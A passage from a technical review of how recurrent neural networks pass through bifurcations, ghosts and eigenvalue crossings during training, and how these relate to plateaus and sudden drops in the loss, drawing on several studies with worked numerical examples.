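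| Neimark–Sacker | 2 | 2.08 | 7.5% |

The agreement is close in all five cases. As the network approached each of the first four bifurcations, its sensitivity rose and its effective rank fell. This pattern need not appear at a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, because a network that already oscillates is also sensitive to weight changes that slightly alter its speed of rotation. The oscillations before and after such a change drift further apart with every turn, so large gradients can persist well beyond the bifurcation. This makes the onset of oscillation harder to locate from gradients alone.

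These networks are favourable cases by design, because each has one known bifurcation and all its other eigenvalues lie strictly inside the unit circle. Hazelden and Shea-Brown do not claim that random networks would show the same clean separation.

### Why one subtask improves while another gets worse

A less controlled experiment shows how the collapse affects learning. Hazelden and Shea-Brown trained one recurrent network on two subtasks at once, and the starting state determined which subtask applied. The activity had to converge to two different fixed points from two outer groups of starting states, and to approach a stable orbit from a central group. Both subtasks used the same two-dimensional output.

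The network learned the fixed points near training step 8,800, when the loss on that subtask dropped abruptly. The loss on the orbit rose at the same time, stayed high for far longer, and came down slowly. The network eventually learned both, so lack of capacity does not explain the delay.

Their explanation starts from the single direction that dominates the update. For each subtask m, let a_m be the rate at which its loss would change along the dominant pattern of activity, the one that a rise in β produces. Let a be the sum of these rates over all subtasks. Gradient descent moves β in proportion to −a, so the loss of subtask m changes at the rate

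dL_m/ds ≈ −c a_m a,

where s now stands for training time and c is a positive constant, the squared length of the gradient of β with respect to the weights. A subtask improves if a_m has the same sign as the total, gets worse if it has the opposite sign, and stays where it is if a_m is zero.

Suppose raising β lowers the fixed-point loss at a rate of 3 and raises the orbit loss at a rate of 1. Then a_m is −3 for the fixed points and +1 for the orbit, and a is −2. With c = 1, the fixed-point loss falls at a rate of 6 and the orbit loss rises at a rate of 2. The total loss falls at a rate of 4, so a plot of the total would show only an improvement.

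Hazelden and Shea-Brown call this effect "tunnel vision". They compared the rule's predicted changes in both losses with the measured changes at the main events of the run. Most predictions were close, and their signs were generally correct. They attribute the few large errors to moments when more than one direction mattered. The effective rank fell sharply when the network learned the fixed points and stayed low during much of the later training. This fits the long delay in learning the orbit, since the weights could make progress in only a few directions.

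Hazelden and Shea-Brown also changed the training updates, rescaling the gradient along the most sensitive directions and leaving the rest to ordinary gradient descent. The loss still made large excursions when they corrected one direction, but fell smoothly when they corrected three. Three would be the expected number if the fixed points needed one direction and the orbit two, but they did not match the three directions to these roles, and they treat the result only as supporting evidence.

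### From a bifurcation to a jump, and not back

All these proofs start from a bifurcation and derive what happens to the gradient. They do not justify inferring a bifurcation from a loss curve. For example, the output of Doya's unit at b = −2.5 can jump without a bifurcation when a starting state changes basins. The gradient may also become large without a bifurcation at that moment if activity passes slowly near a ghost, the remnant of a vanished fixed point.

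Hazelden and Shea-Brown warn against assuming that "every loss jump or rank collapse corresponds to an isolated classical bifurcation". A peak in sensitivity or a fall in effective rank can also come from changes in slow activity or from other critical transitions. They recommend using these measurements, which take little compute, to find the interesting moments of a training run, and then searching for fixed and slow points.

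In one experiment, they took a network trained on 15 cognitive tasks, kept its weights fixed and gradually changed one input, the signal that separates the memory period from the response period. The sensitivity peaked at different values of the input in different tasks. For one memory task, they also traced the fixed points and found that, in the range where the sensitivity peaked, the network changed from a single stable fixed point to a ring of nearly stationary states that could store a direction. They did not check the peaks in the other 14 tasks this way.

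A bifurcation need not cause a visible jump in the loss either. It may happen in a part of state space that the training sequences never visit, or teacher forcing may suppress its effect. Estimating how often bifurcations and jumps coincide would require listing all of both in the same training runs. SCYFI could make such a count possible for piecewise-linear networks, but Eisenmann and colleagues used it to explain selected jumps and did not count the bifurcations that left the loss curve smooth.

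## Studies that follow a network's eigenvalues as it learns

Eisenmann and colleagues' theorems don't cover the Hopf bifurcation, and Hazelden and Shea-Brown's approximation holds only near it. The most direct evidence of how a network in training passes from a fixed point to sustained oscillation comes from experiments. Researchers save the weights at many points during training, find the fixed points for each saved set, compute the eigenvalues at those fixed points and compare the eigenvalues' path with the learning curve.

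### A task that needs an internal clock

*On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs* (DelMastro, Arora and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a task with a hidden cycle. At every time step, the network receives a randomly chosen symbol, a or b, and must output one of two states. The correct output for b is always state 2. For a, it is state 1 during the "day" and state 2 during the "night", each of which lasts five time steps. The input doesn't indicate whether it is day or night, so the network has to keep track of the ten-step cycle in its own activity.

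DelMastro and colleagues trained networks of 32 tanh units on sequences of 60 time steps, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Training also adjusted the starting state, so a network could begin each sequence at the right phase of its rhythm. They measured accuracy separately for the two symbols. A network without a clock can answer *b* correctly but can only guess on *a*, which gives 50% accuracy.

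Every network learned in three phases. Accuracy on b became perfect early, while accuracy on a rose slowly from 50%. This plateau lasted at least half of training on average. Accuracy on a then rose from below 65% to above 90% in much less time, before climbing slowly past 99%. Networks with gated units, which have extra connections that control how long they hold information, went through the same phases.

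### The pair of eigenvalues that leaves the unit circle

At each training step, DelMastro and colleagues found the fixed points for an endless run of a's and for an endless run of b's, and computed the modulus (distance from zero) of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue.

At the start of training, each symbol had a single, stable fixed point. Under repeated b's, the activity moved to a point where the network correctly output state 2. Under repeated a's, it moved to a point where both answers had a probability of about 0.5. During the plateau, the largest eigenvalues became a complex pair, so the activity spiralled into the fixed point, and the spiral took longer and longer to die out.

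When the modulus passed 1, the fixed point lost its stability and the activity began to circle it indefinitely, as happens in a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. To confirm this, DelMastro and colleagues ran the networks on constant input and found the stable orbits directly. The oscillation was quasi-periodic at first, and its period approached ten steps as training went on. Across 15 training runs, accuracy on a passed 75% at an average modulus close to 1.

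Under random input, the trained networks' hidden states formed two rings, one for each possible latest symbol. Position along a ring corresponded to the time of day.

The fixed point for symbol b usually lost its stability later, after accuracy on a had left the plateau. DelMastro and colleagues also examined the networks at zero input. In some networks, two additional fixed points appeared there and vanished before the end of training. There is no obvious reason for such bifurcations to affect the learning curve, because the training sequences never include zero input.

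### Finite sequences blur the boundary

An eigenvalue modulus of 1 is the boundary between decay and growth over unlimited time. Training sequences are finite, however, and over 60 steps slow decay differs little from no decay. The table gives the size of a small disturbance as a percentage of its starting size.

| Modulus | After 60 steps | After 180 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 0.98 | 30% | 3% |
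| 0.99 | 55% | 16% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.01 | 182% | 600% |

With an eigenvalue modulus of 0.99, more than half the amplitude remains at the end of a 60-step sequence. That could be enough for the output to distinguish day from night, even though the only attractor is a resting state. A network therefore does not strictly need a bifurcation to perform well on such sequences.

When DelMastro and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 180 steps instead of 60, the average modulus at which accuracy passed 75% was higher. Decay alone would explain little of this increase, because an oscillation needs a modulus of about 0.989 to keep half its amplitude over 60 steps and about 0.996 over 180, both still below 1.

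Their own explanation is that a longer sequence requires a more precise period. Suppose a network oscillates with a period of 10.1 steps instead of 10. It lags by 0.6 of a step after 60 steps and by 1.8 steps after 180. Day and night last only five steps each, so the lag would make about 12% of the answers wrong at the end of the short sequence and about 36% at the end of the long one. A network can have a stable oscillation and still fail because its frequency is slightly off, and the modulus does not measure frequency. In the longer task, accuracy began to rise, on average, only after the fixed point had become unstable.

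### Whether the crossing causes the improvement

The trained networks' oscillation is unsurprising, because no network could do this task indefinitely without some persistent rhythm. The timing is more informative, but most of the evidence about it is correlational. Modulus and accuracy both rise during training, and a third change, such as the growth of the connections that carry the rhythm, might cause both. The 75% mark is also a choice, and an average over 15 runs can hide individual runs in which accuracy improved first.

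One of the runs on 180-step sequences is harder to explain by a shared upward trend, because the two curves reversed together. Accuracy on a left the plateau around training step 640, fell back to it from about step 750 to step 1,200, and then rose for good. The fixed points became unstable during the first rise and regained their stability after accuracy had dropped. This is a single run, and it doesn't establish the direction of cause.

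A stricter test would be to rescale the recurrent weights after each training step to keep the modulus just below 1, and check whether accuracy still rose. DelMastro and colleagues did not try this, and they did not measure whether the gradient grew near the crossing, as the theory of learning at bifurcations would predict.

The fixed points under constant input only approximate the network's behavior during the task. The symbols are random, so runs of the same symbol last only two steps on average, and the activity keeps switching between two update rules. The rhythm may persist while one of the two fixed points is still stable, if growth under one symbol outweighs decay under the other. This could explain why accuracy on *a* sometimes improved before the fixed point for *b* lost its stability.

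DelMastro and colleagues say their analysis may not carry over to other tasks. Their networks were small and learned within one or two passes through the data. In preliminary experiments on tasks where the right answer also depends on the previous state, learning took longer, and they expect that searching for fixed points at closely spaced training steps may become infeasible.

### A similar plateau without oscillation

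Their second task requires the network to measure an interval instead of following a rhythm. Most inputs are now a null symbol, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. Symbol b again calls for state 2. The correct answer to symbol a depends on whether the time since the last a or b exceeds a threshold, which the paper gives as 5 steps in one place and 10 in another.

Learning again had three phases, with a plateau on the part of the task that depends on time, but this time no oscillation appeared. Under the null symbol, the network began with a single stable fixed point, and its activity collapsed to that point whatever the current answer was. A second stable fixed point appeared as the plateau ended, around step 89 of about 450 training steps (standard deviation 18 over 15 runs).

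From then on, each answer had its own fixed point. An input of a or b pushes the activity away from that point, and the activity drifts back during null symbols. In the fully trained network, the return takes about as many steps as the threshold, so the remaining distance works as a timer. The last phase of learning was slow because training still had to adjust the speed of the return.

DelMastro and colleagues do not name the bifurcation, but it was probably a saddle-node. Whatever its type, it differs from the one in the rhythm task, even though the learning curves have the same three phases. The shape of a plateau therefore does not show which change in the activity dynamics ends it.

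### Steering a mass whose velocity is hidden

In a control task, a plateau can end when a complex pair moves into the unit circle. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained networks of 100 tanh units to bring a moving mass to rest at a target. The mass has position p and velocity v, and the network's output is a force f:

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + f(t)

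The network receives the position but not the velocity. The loss is the squared distance of both from zero, averaged over an episode of 50 time steps. Because the force changes the next position, the network's output affects its later input, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop.

Early in training the recurrent connections are weak, so the network has practically no memory and the force depends only on the current position. For a network with linear units, f(t) = s p(t), where s is the overlap between the input and output weights: multiply each unit's input weight by its output weight and add up the products. Inserting this into the equations for the mass gives the matrix

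[1 1; s 1],

with a semicolon between its two rows. Its eigenvalues satisfy (1 − λ)² = s, and therefore

λ = 1 ± √s.

If s is positive, one eigenvalue is greater than 1 and the force drives the mass away from the target. If s is negative, the eigenvalues are 1 ± i√|s| and their modulus is √(1 + |s|), which also exceeds 1. The force then pulls the mass back toward the target, but the mass overshoots in wider and wider swings. At s = 0 there is no force and the mass keeps moving at its initial velocity. No value of s makes the system stable, so a network that responds only to the current position cannot solve the task.

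The two kinds of instability, however, amplify disturbances at very different rates. For s = −0.04 the modulus is 1.02, and an oscillation grows 2.7-fold over 50 steps. For s = +0.04 the larger eigenvalue is 1.2, and a disturbance grows about 9,100-fold over the same period. This difference explains why the overlap became small and negative in all of Ger and Barak's networks, whatever its initial value. The loss fell quickly during this change and then plateaued.

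To get off the plateau, a network needs an estimate of the velocity. It can obtain one by comparing the current position with the previous one, which requires recurrent connections that carry the previous position forward. Suppose the force is

f(t) = −0.14 p(t) + 0.10 p(t−1).

This is the same as −0.04 p(t) − 0.10 [p(t) − p(t−1)], a pull towards the target combined with a brake. The eigenvalues now solve

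λ³ − 2λ² + 1.14λ − 0.10 = 0,

and the complex pair has a modulus of about 0.97. Over 50 steps, the swings shrink to about a fifth of their size.

In Ger and Barak's experiments, the plateau ended when the pair of eigenvalues entered the unit circle. The mass still swung many times before settling at that point. The loss then dropped again as training shortened the approach to the target and removed the swings. Their analysis describes a change of stability. It does not show that a limit cycle disappeared, because the analysis is linear and linear systems have no isolated closed orbits.

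### Eigenvalues of the network and its environment together

The eigenvalues of the recurrent weight matrix W are no guide to this change. In the example with the brake, W only has to carry the previous position forward one step, and a matrix that does this can have all its eigenvalues at zero. The matrix of a network with no recurrent connections also has all its eigenvalues at zero, but the mass is unstable under that network and stable under the one with the brake.

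Ger and Barak therefore combined the mass and the network in one matrix. One block describes how the mass moves by itself, another contains W, and the other two describe how the force affects the mass and how the mass's position affects the network. The stages of learning appear in the eigenvalues of this joint matrix. Whenever a network's outputs influence its later inputs, whether the whole system oscillates or settles depends on both the network and the system it acts on.

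The researchers explain the plateau by a conflict between the beginning and the end of an episode. A stronger pull reduces the error in the first few steps but makes later swings grow faster. They therefore predicted that episode length would determine which way the pair of eigenvalues moves. To test this, they started several networks from the same weights and varied the length. Short episodes drove the pair further from the unit circle, and long ones brought it closer. This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in time, because they changed one condition and the eigenvalues responded as predicted. The result supports their account of why the pair moves, but does not separately test whether the crossing itself makes the loss drop.

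The conflict also made the weights oscillate. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples, the overlap s swung between more and less negative values from one update to the next, and the loss went up and down with it. Adam removed the oscillation and usually shortened the plateau, although some plateaus remained.

The same pattern appeared in a harder task, in which the network moved a cursor along a path made of four sine waves. The loss fell in steps. At each step, the network learned to follow the next higher frequency, and the eigenvalues of W changed. While the network was learning the second frequency, its performance on the first temporarily declined, much as Hazelden and Shea-Brown saw one subtask get worse when another improved.

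### A test loss that falls, peaks and falls

Ger and Barak also trained an identical network, with the same initial weights, to imitate an already trained network's responses to random inputs, so its outputs had no effect on its inputs during training. They then tested it on steering the real mass.

The test loss fell, rose to a sharp peak and fell again. It ended about four orders of magnitude lower, while the training loss fell by only about one and showed little sign of the recovery from the peak. Epoch-wise double descent follows the same pattern, but its training and test data normally come from the same source. Here the test was a different task, because errors in the force could feed back into the input only during the test.

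Ger and Barak attribute the imitator's peak to output weights that grew unchecked, since the imitation loss does not depend on what the force does to the mass. They do not report that this peak coincided with a change of stability, and found such a coincidence only for the network trained in the closed loop.

By the formula for early training, this growth could produce a peak without any crossing. If the overlap went from −0.04 to −0.5, the modulus would rise from 1.02 to about 1.22, and in the linear approximation a swing would grow 25,000-fold over 50 steps instead of 2.7-fold. The system would be unstable before this change and much more unstable after it. The test loss would peak where the instability was strongest, and the pair would enter the unit circle somewhere on the way down.

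### Sharp drops while every mode remains stable

Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Learning to Integrate in Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed a task that does not require the eigenvalues to reach the stability boundary. A continuous-time network of linear units receives random noise and should output a leaky running sum of past inputs, in which the influence of each input decays as e^(−c\*t) for a target rate c\*.

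If the initial recurrent weights are small, the eigenvalues of W form a small disc around zero. Training moves one of them out of the disc to 1 − c\*. Since the leak subtracts 1, the corresponding eigenvalue of the Jacobian ends at −c\*, to the left of the imaginary axis. The network acquires a long memory and remains stable throughout training.

The loss nevertheless stays almost level for a long time and then drops sharply. Part of the delay is the time the input and output weights take to line up and grow. They grow exponentially, so this time is proportional to the logarithm of how small they were at the start. Starting at a scale of 10⁻⁴ takes about twice as long as starting at 10⁻².

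The steep fall comes from the motion of the eigenvalue. Let c be the network's current decay rate and s the training time. If the input and output weights are held at their final size, then as long as c is much larger than c\*, Bordelon and colleagues' equations reduce to

dc/ds = −3 / (2c²).

The rate changes a hundred times faster at c = 0.1 than at c = 1. The cause resembles the way small effects accumulate near a bifurcation. But c slows down again as it approaches c\* and never reaches zero. So an eigenvalue can accelerate towards the boundary during a sudden drop in the loss without crossing it.

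A second target was a damped oscillation, e^(−c\*t) cos(ω\*t), which requires a complex pair of eigenvalues. Bordelon and colleagues could not derive how the pair leaves the disc, so they started with a pair already outside it. In a network of 250 units with c\* = 0.1 and ω\* = 1, the pair followed a complicated path to 0.9 ± i, which a two-unit model reproduced closely. The network learned to oscillate at the right frequency without a Hopf bifurcation. Its Jacobian's eigenvalues ended at −0.1 ± i, so an oscillation keeps 53% of its amplitude over each cycle.

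If the initial weights are large, the eigenvalues may not visibly move. In one network, the initial eigenvalues lay in a disc of radius 0.98, which already contained the target eigenvalue of 0.7. The network learned by combining decay rates it already had, so the learning would not have been visible from its eigenvalues alone. According to Bordelon and colleagues, networks learn this way roughly when 1 − c\* is smaller than the radius of the initial disc.

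### Turning down a trained oscillator

Another approach is to weaken a network that already oscillates. Ingrosso and Abbott (2019), in *Training dynamically balanced excitatory-inhibitory networks*, trained networks to produce periodic signals without any time-varying input. They then multiplied all the recurrent weights by a gain g. At low gain the activity came to rest. As they raised g towards 1, a complex pair of eigenvalues crossed the imaginary axis and an oscillation grew from the fixed point through a supercritical Hopf bifurcation.

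The eigenvalues also predict the frequency approximately. Let λ be one of the leading pair of eigenvalues of W D, the weight matrix multiplied by the slopes of the units. With gain g, the corresponding eigenvalue of the Jacobian is about (gλ − 1)/τ. Its real part is zero when g = 1/Re λ, where Re and Im stand for the real and imaginary parts. The frequency in cycles per unit of time is then

f ≈ Im λ / (2πτ Re λ).

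This is only approximate because the fixed point and the slopes change with the gain, and because a large oscillation is no longer a sine wave. Ingrosso and Abbott found a leading complex pair in networks with different sizes, output functions and training methods, including backpropagation through time. The simple account works when one frequency dominates the signal.

The experiment shows that the network passes through a Hopf bifurcation between oscillation and rest when all its weights shrink together. Training changes each weight separately, so it may take the weights along a different path, where oscillation could begin without a Hopf bifurcation, as it can in the two-unit network.

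### Learning a cosine in an echo state network

An echo state network has fixed random recurrent connections, and training sets only its output weights. The network feeds its output back to all its units. Hakim and Karma (2026), in *Theory of temporal pattern learning in echo state networks*, worked out what training must do for such a network to produce a low-amplitude cosine wave. They drove the network with the desired signal for one period, calculated the output weights in a single least-squares fit, and then let the network run by itself.

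After the fit, the zero state has a complex pair of eigenvalues close to ±iω, where ω is the target frequency. Close to the axis, the amplitude r of the oscillation follows the Hopf normal form

r′ = μr − κr³,

where μ is the real part of the pair and κ measures how strongly the flattening of tanh limits growth. The cycle has r² = μ/κ. Since the target fixes r, a successful fit has to place the pair at μ = κr². With r = 0.05, which corresponds to a cosine of amplitude 0.1, κ is about 5.2 in large networks, and μ is therefore only about 0.013. In an oscillator trained for a small amplitude, the pair stays close to the axis even when learning is complete. After a disturbance, the amplitude recovers at a rate of 2μ, which takes about 38 time units, or roughly two periods of the cosine that Hakim and Karma used.

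The normal form also shows how training can go wrong without raising the loss. If κ is negative, the fit puts the pair on the stable side of the axis and the resulting cycle is unstable. The network reproduces the cosine over one period, but even a tiny disturbance makes it drift away from the cycle. This happened often in networks of 10 units and almost never in networks of 100 or more. The error over one period is close to zero whether the cycle is stable or unstable, so the training loss does not distinguish the two.

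Stability is less certain when the target signal contains several frequencies, even in large networks. Hakim and Karma trained networks of 500 units on an approximate sawtooth made of three sine waves. With a period of 20 time units, 12 of 100 networks had a stable cycle, compared with 97 of 100 for a period of 40. Their theory correctly predicted whether the cycle was stable in all but one of 400 cases.

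A network can oscillate stably even if its zero state has extra unstable eigenvalues. One network with stronger random connections had seven besides the pair that produced the cosine. Its oscillation was still stable because it pushed the units towards the flatter parts of tanh, which damped the other patterns. If the target amplitude was too small, this damping was too weak and learning failed.

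This theory describes a finished oscillator and has no learning curve, because a single calculation produces the weights. *One step back, two steps forward* (2018) followed the output weights of a similar network trial by trial as it learned to produce signals of different frequencies. A new limit cycle appeared after each trial. Under LMS, a simple error-correcting rule, that cycle was gone after the next trial, and the network ended with one limit cycle. Under FORCE, which also takes past activity into account, the cycles survived and the network ended with a set of them. Comparing the network only before and after training would not have revealed the cycles that disappeared under LMS.

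Oscillation can also emerge when the task does not require it. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025), networks had to respond after a delay. Some did so with a slow point and others with a limit cycle, and the number that used limit cycles changed with the length of the delay.

### From chaos to a steady output

Most of these networks start training with a stable fixed point. A large network with strong random connections is often chaotic instead, with activity that fluctuates irregularly and tiny differences between starting states that grow. *Learning limit cycles via Hebbian synaptic plasticity* (2026) reports that such random networks either settle at a fixed point or become chaotic, depending on their parameters, and do not form stable cycles spontaneously. In that study, an external drive combined with Hebbian weight changes put a network on a limit cycle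 that persisted after the drive and the weight changes stopped. A large network may therefore have to reach oscillation from chaos, where a single pair of eigenvalues does not fully describe the dynamics.

In *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Vaidya (2026) developed a theory of how learning brings a chaotic network to rest. Again, training changes only the output weights, and the network feeds its output back to its units. The target output is constant. The weights change while the network runs, but about 140 times more slowly than a single unit's activity.

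The theory replaces the influence of all the other units on any one unit by its statistical average, an approximation that becomes exact in infinitely large networks. As the output grows, the feedback pushes the units towards the flat ends of tanh, where they respond less to one another. The fluctuations die out when

g² × (average squared slope of the units) = 1,

where g is the strength of the random connections. For g = 1.3, the average squared slope has to fall to about 0.59. This happens when the output has reached 20% of its target. The learning rate affects how soon the network gets there but not the critical output itself.

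Vaidya simulated 33 networks of 5,000 units. The fluctuations disappeared when the output reached about the predicted value, and from then on the output rose smoothly. By that point the output had already covered a fifth of the distance to the target, so the transition came after learning had started.

The networks also differed in how long their output took to start rising, which the theory does not predict. Before comparing the average curves with the theory, Vaidya shifted each run in time so that they all reached 80% of the target together. The close agreement therefore confirms the predicted shape of the curve but does not test when learning starts. The theory does not cover training that changes the recurrent connections, which Vaidya leaves to future work.

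## Sudden learning without a bifurcation, and changes the loss curve hides

In Bordelon and colleagues' linear network, the loss dropped sharply even though every eigenvalue stayed on the stable side of the boundary. A nonlinear network can also learn suddenly without gaining or losing a fixed point. *A ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) analyses an example with only one state variable and one trainable parameter.

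### A system that learns to wait

The activity follows the equation

x′ = x² + r,

and training adjusts r. This is the saddle-node normal form with the signs of the state and the parameter reversed, so the system has two fixed points for negative r and none for positive r.

The state x starts at 0, and the output should be 0 until time T and 1 from T to 2T. The output is an S-shaped function of x that rises around a threshold, and Dinc and colleagues call the curve's steepness the confidence. To solve the problem by hand, they let the confidence and threshold go to infinity, so the output switches from 0 to 1 when x becomes infinite.

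For positive r the solution is

x(t) = √r tan(√r t),

which becomes infinite when √r t reaches π/2, at time π/(2√r). Setting this time equal to T gives the best value of r,

r* = π²/(4T²),

or about 0.00025 for T = 100. With this value, x has reached only 0.016 at time 50. It is about 1 at time 99 and infinite at time 100. The slow region around zero is a ghost, although no fixed point has vanished there during training.

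The loss is the length of time for which the output is wrong:

L(r) = |T − π/(2√r)| if r ≥ r*/4, and L(r) = T if r is smaller.

### The loss collapses while r stays positive

Dinc and colleagues started plain gradient descent at r = 10r*, where the system responds at about time 32, much too early. Above r*, the slope of the loss is π/(4r^(3/2)), so the loss is 32 times as steep at r* as at the start. If we treat the training steps as continuous, r^(5/2) falls at a constant rate. For T = 100 and a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰, training proceeds as follows.

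| Training step | r / r* | Response time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 32 | 68 |
| 770 | 7.6 | 36 | 64 |
| 1,400 | 3.8 | 51 | 49 |
| 1,500 | 2.3 | 66 | 34 |
| 1,535 | 1.0 | 100 | 0 |

The loss falls by only 4 units over half of the training time, and by 34 in the last 35 steps. In the simulation by Dinc and colleagues, the loss also dropped sharply around step 1,500. Since r was positive throughout, the system never had a fixed point and did not go through a bifurcation.

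The result depends on r starting above r*. Dinc and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that a randomly initialised network is unlikely to have useful fixed points unless its connections are strong enough to make it chaotic.

### Why crossing the bifurcation stops learning

At r*, the slope of the loss jumps from −2T³/π² on the left to +2T³/π² on the right (about ±200,000 for T = 100), rather than shrinking to zero as it would at a smooth minimum. Gradient descent therefore keeps moving r back and forth across the minimum.

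A large enough step takes r below r*/4. The response would then come after time 2T, when the trial has ended, so the output is 0 throughout. A slightly different r gives the same output and the same loss, so the gradient is zero and training stops. The critical learning rate α* is the one at which a single step from r* covers the distance ¾r*:

α* × 2T³/π² = ¾r*, and therefore α* = (3π⁴/32) T⁻⁵.

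For T = 100, the critical rate is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and simulations at or above that rate failed to learn. Doubling the waiting time lowers the critical rate 32-fold, or 16-fold if one averages the loss over time instead of summing it.

The bifurcation at r = 0 lies inside this flat region. Past the bifurcation, the state settles at the stable fixed point and the system would never respond, however long the trial lasted. Unlike Doya's oscillator, which has to cross a bifurcation to learn its task, this system has to avoid one. The gradient already vanishes at r*/4, before the bifurcation, so a stalled training run does not prove that a fixed point has appeared.

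### The same behaviour in networks of 100 units

Dinc and colleagues then trained recurrent networks of 100 tanh units on the waiting task. They restricted the weight matrix to rank one, meaning that W = mnᵀ for two lists of numbers m and n. The units then influence one another only through the weighted sum κ = nᵀx, which obeys an equation of its own:

τ κ′ = −κ + nᵀ tanh(mκ + b).

Here b holds the biases. One can plot κ′ against κ, and every point where the curve crosses zero is a fixed point.

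In a network trained at a low learning rate, part of this curve moved close to zero without touching it. As it did, the loss dropped abruptly and the gradient grew. The network had exactly one fixed point after every epoch, at least for κ between −15 and 15. Its loss oscillated, as in the one-parameter system, until training made the curve bend more sharply around the ghost. At a higher learning rate, the same network went through a saddle-node bifurcation. Its gradient fell almost to zero, and it did not recover.

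To test whether confidence was the obstacle, Dinc and colleagues trained 100 rank-one networks for 6,000 epochs at a high learning rate. 74 networks learned the task at some point, but 48 of the 100 were stuck at the end, with accuracy below 50% throughout the last 50 epochs. At least 22 networks must therefore have learned the task and then lost it. An earlier version of the paper, which also counted networks at exactly 50%, reports 54 stuck networks. When Dinc and colleagues lowered the confidence and continued training, the stuck networks learned the task again.

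The confidence affects only how the network's output depends on κ, so lowering it leaves the fixed points where they are. Lowering it also makes the output respond slightly to small changes in κ, which restores a gradient. The experiment supports the explanation that the networks were stuck because a confidently wrong output gave them no gradient. In full-rank networks with a harder task, lowering the confidence also raised accuracy, in some cases to 100%, but setting it too low prevented lasting learning.

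### A bifurcation and a ghost in the same learning curve

In the harder task, a network must remember a cue, either +1 or −1, and output it after a delay. Dinc and colleagues followed a rank-two network, whose activity they could plot in a plane, and saw its loss drop sharply twice.

The two drops in this run were similar but had different causes. The first came with a bifurcation that gave the network two stable states, one for each cue. The network could then tell the cues apart but answered too early. At the second drop, two ghosts formed, one on the path to each answer, and delayed the response.

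A full-rank network went through a similar sequence, gaining two fixed points during the early fall in the loss and a ghost later. The ghost delayed the answer to only one of the cues. For the other cue, the activity followed a curved path that took long enough to delay the answer. Dinc and colleagues present these as representative runs and do not estimate how often each mechanism occurs.

### A reorganisation that shows only as a brief spike

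Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, looked for internal changes during the plateau. They trained piecewise-linear networks of 40 units to add two numbers. The network receives a random number at each of 40 time steps, and a second input marks two of these numbers. The network must output their sum at the end, so it has to hold the first in memory.

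One network stayed on the plateau for about 2,500 epochs. Around epoch 800, its loss spiked briefly and returned to its old level, but its weights changed abruptly at the spike and did not change back. Haputhanthri and colleagues also searched for slow points before and after the spike, and found that the points had formed a single arm in activity space until a second arm appeared at the spike.

At about epoch 2,500 the slow points spread into a plane-like structure, and this time the loss fell permanently. Haputhanthri and colleagues call both events "geometric restructuring", the first hidden and the second explicit, and regard the hidden one as a step towards the solution. Their evidence is the order of events in one network, and they did not test whether the network could have learned without the hidden event.

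The statistical comparison covers only the visible jumps, and how often hidden events occur remains unknown. Of 20 networks trained in the same way, 19 learned the task. Haputhanthri and colleagues measured the singular values of the weight matrix and of its updates, which indicate how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs. Averages over the 100 epochs around the jump differed significantly from averages taken about 400 epochs later (p < 0.001, Wilcoxon signed-rank test).

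In the same 19 networks, the weight updates pointed more directly towards the final weights after the jump than before it. On the plateau, their alignment was poor, though better than chance. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that plateaus occur partly because the gradient is small and partly because it points in a poor direction.

To test whether slow activity matters, they added a penalty that discouraged half the units from changing their activity between time steps. The penalty contains no information about the right answer. Networks of 50 units with very strong random connections had to judge which of two inputs delivered more pulses. None of 20 networks left the plateau within 30,000 epochs without the penalty, while 14 of 20 learned the task with it. This is better evidence of causation than the coincidence in time, although the penalty might also help by reducing chaotic activity.

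### From "bifurcation" to "geometric restructuring"

In the earlier workshop paper *Why Do Recurrent Neural Networks Suddenly Learn?*, Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2024) identified "high-dimensional bifurcations" as the link between the plateau and the rapid learning that followed. Essex and colleagues object that the workshop paper redefined a bifurcation as a "qualitative change in the arrangement of the slow-point (attractor) landscape" and detected it by a sudden change in the loss. This method cannot test whether bifurcations cause loss jumps, because it counts every jump as a bifurcation.

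The later paper gives a different reason for the new term, which is that slow points are not necessarily fixed points, so a change in their number or arrangement need not be a bifurcation. Haputhanthri and colleagues support this with 100 rank-one networks trained on the addition task, 97 of which learned it. These networks stored a number by developing a flat stretch in the curve of κ′ against κ. On this stretch κ hardly changes, so it keeps whatever value the input gives it.

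Bifurcations were common at the moment of learning but not necessary. The average number of fixed points jumped at the end of the plateau, which suggests bifurcations, but about a fifth of the successful networks had only one fixed point while the flat stretch grew and afterward. Accuracy rose with the length of the stretch (average rank correlation 0.87) but showed no clear relation to the number of fixed points.

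The new term fits this evidence better but is less precise. A bifurcation has a mathematical criterion, such as an eigenvalue reaching zero, whereas Haputhanthri and colleagues confirmed the restructuring in their 19 networks by visual inspection.

Slow points can also differ between networks that perform equally well. Haviv, Rivkind and Barak (2019), in *Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to classify a stimulus after a delay. The networks performed similarly on the task but differed greatly when the delay was longer than in training. Each memory corresponded to a slow point, and the speed of the activity there explained how long the memory lasted. A loss measured only at the training delay would not reveal this difference.

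### Bifurcations behind a smooth learning curve

In *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients*, Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues (2019) found bifurcations during training but saw no connection between them and jumps in performance. After each epoch, they ran the network on a constant input, discarded the start of the run and plotted the values its activity kept returning to. They compared an LSTM (a widely used gated network), a "stable" LSTM whose weights they kept in a range that allows only one attractor, and an orthogonal network, whose recurrent weight matrix preserves the length of the state.

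On the sine-wave task that Sussillo and Barak used, the LSTM began to oscillate through a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. The stable LSTM could not, and its mean squared error stayed at 0.49, close to the roughly 0.5 that always outputting zero would give. The orthogonal network reached an error of 0.0041, slightly better than the LSTM's 0.0048.

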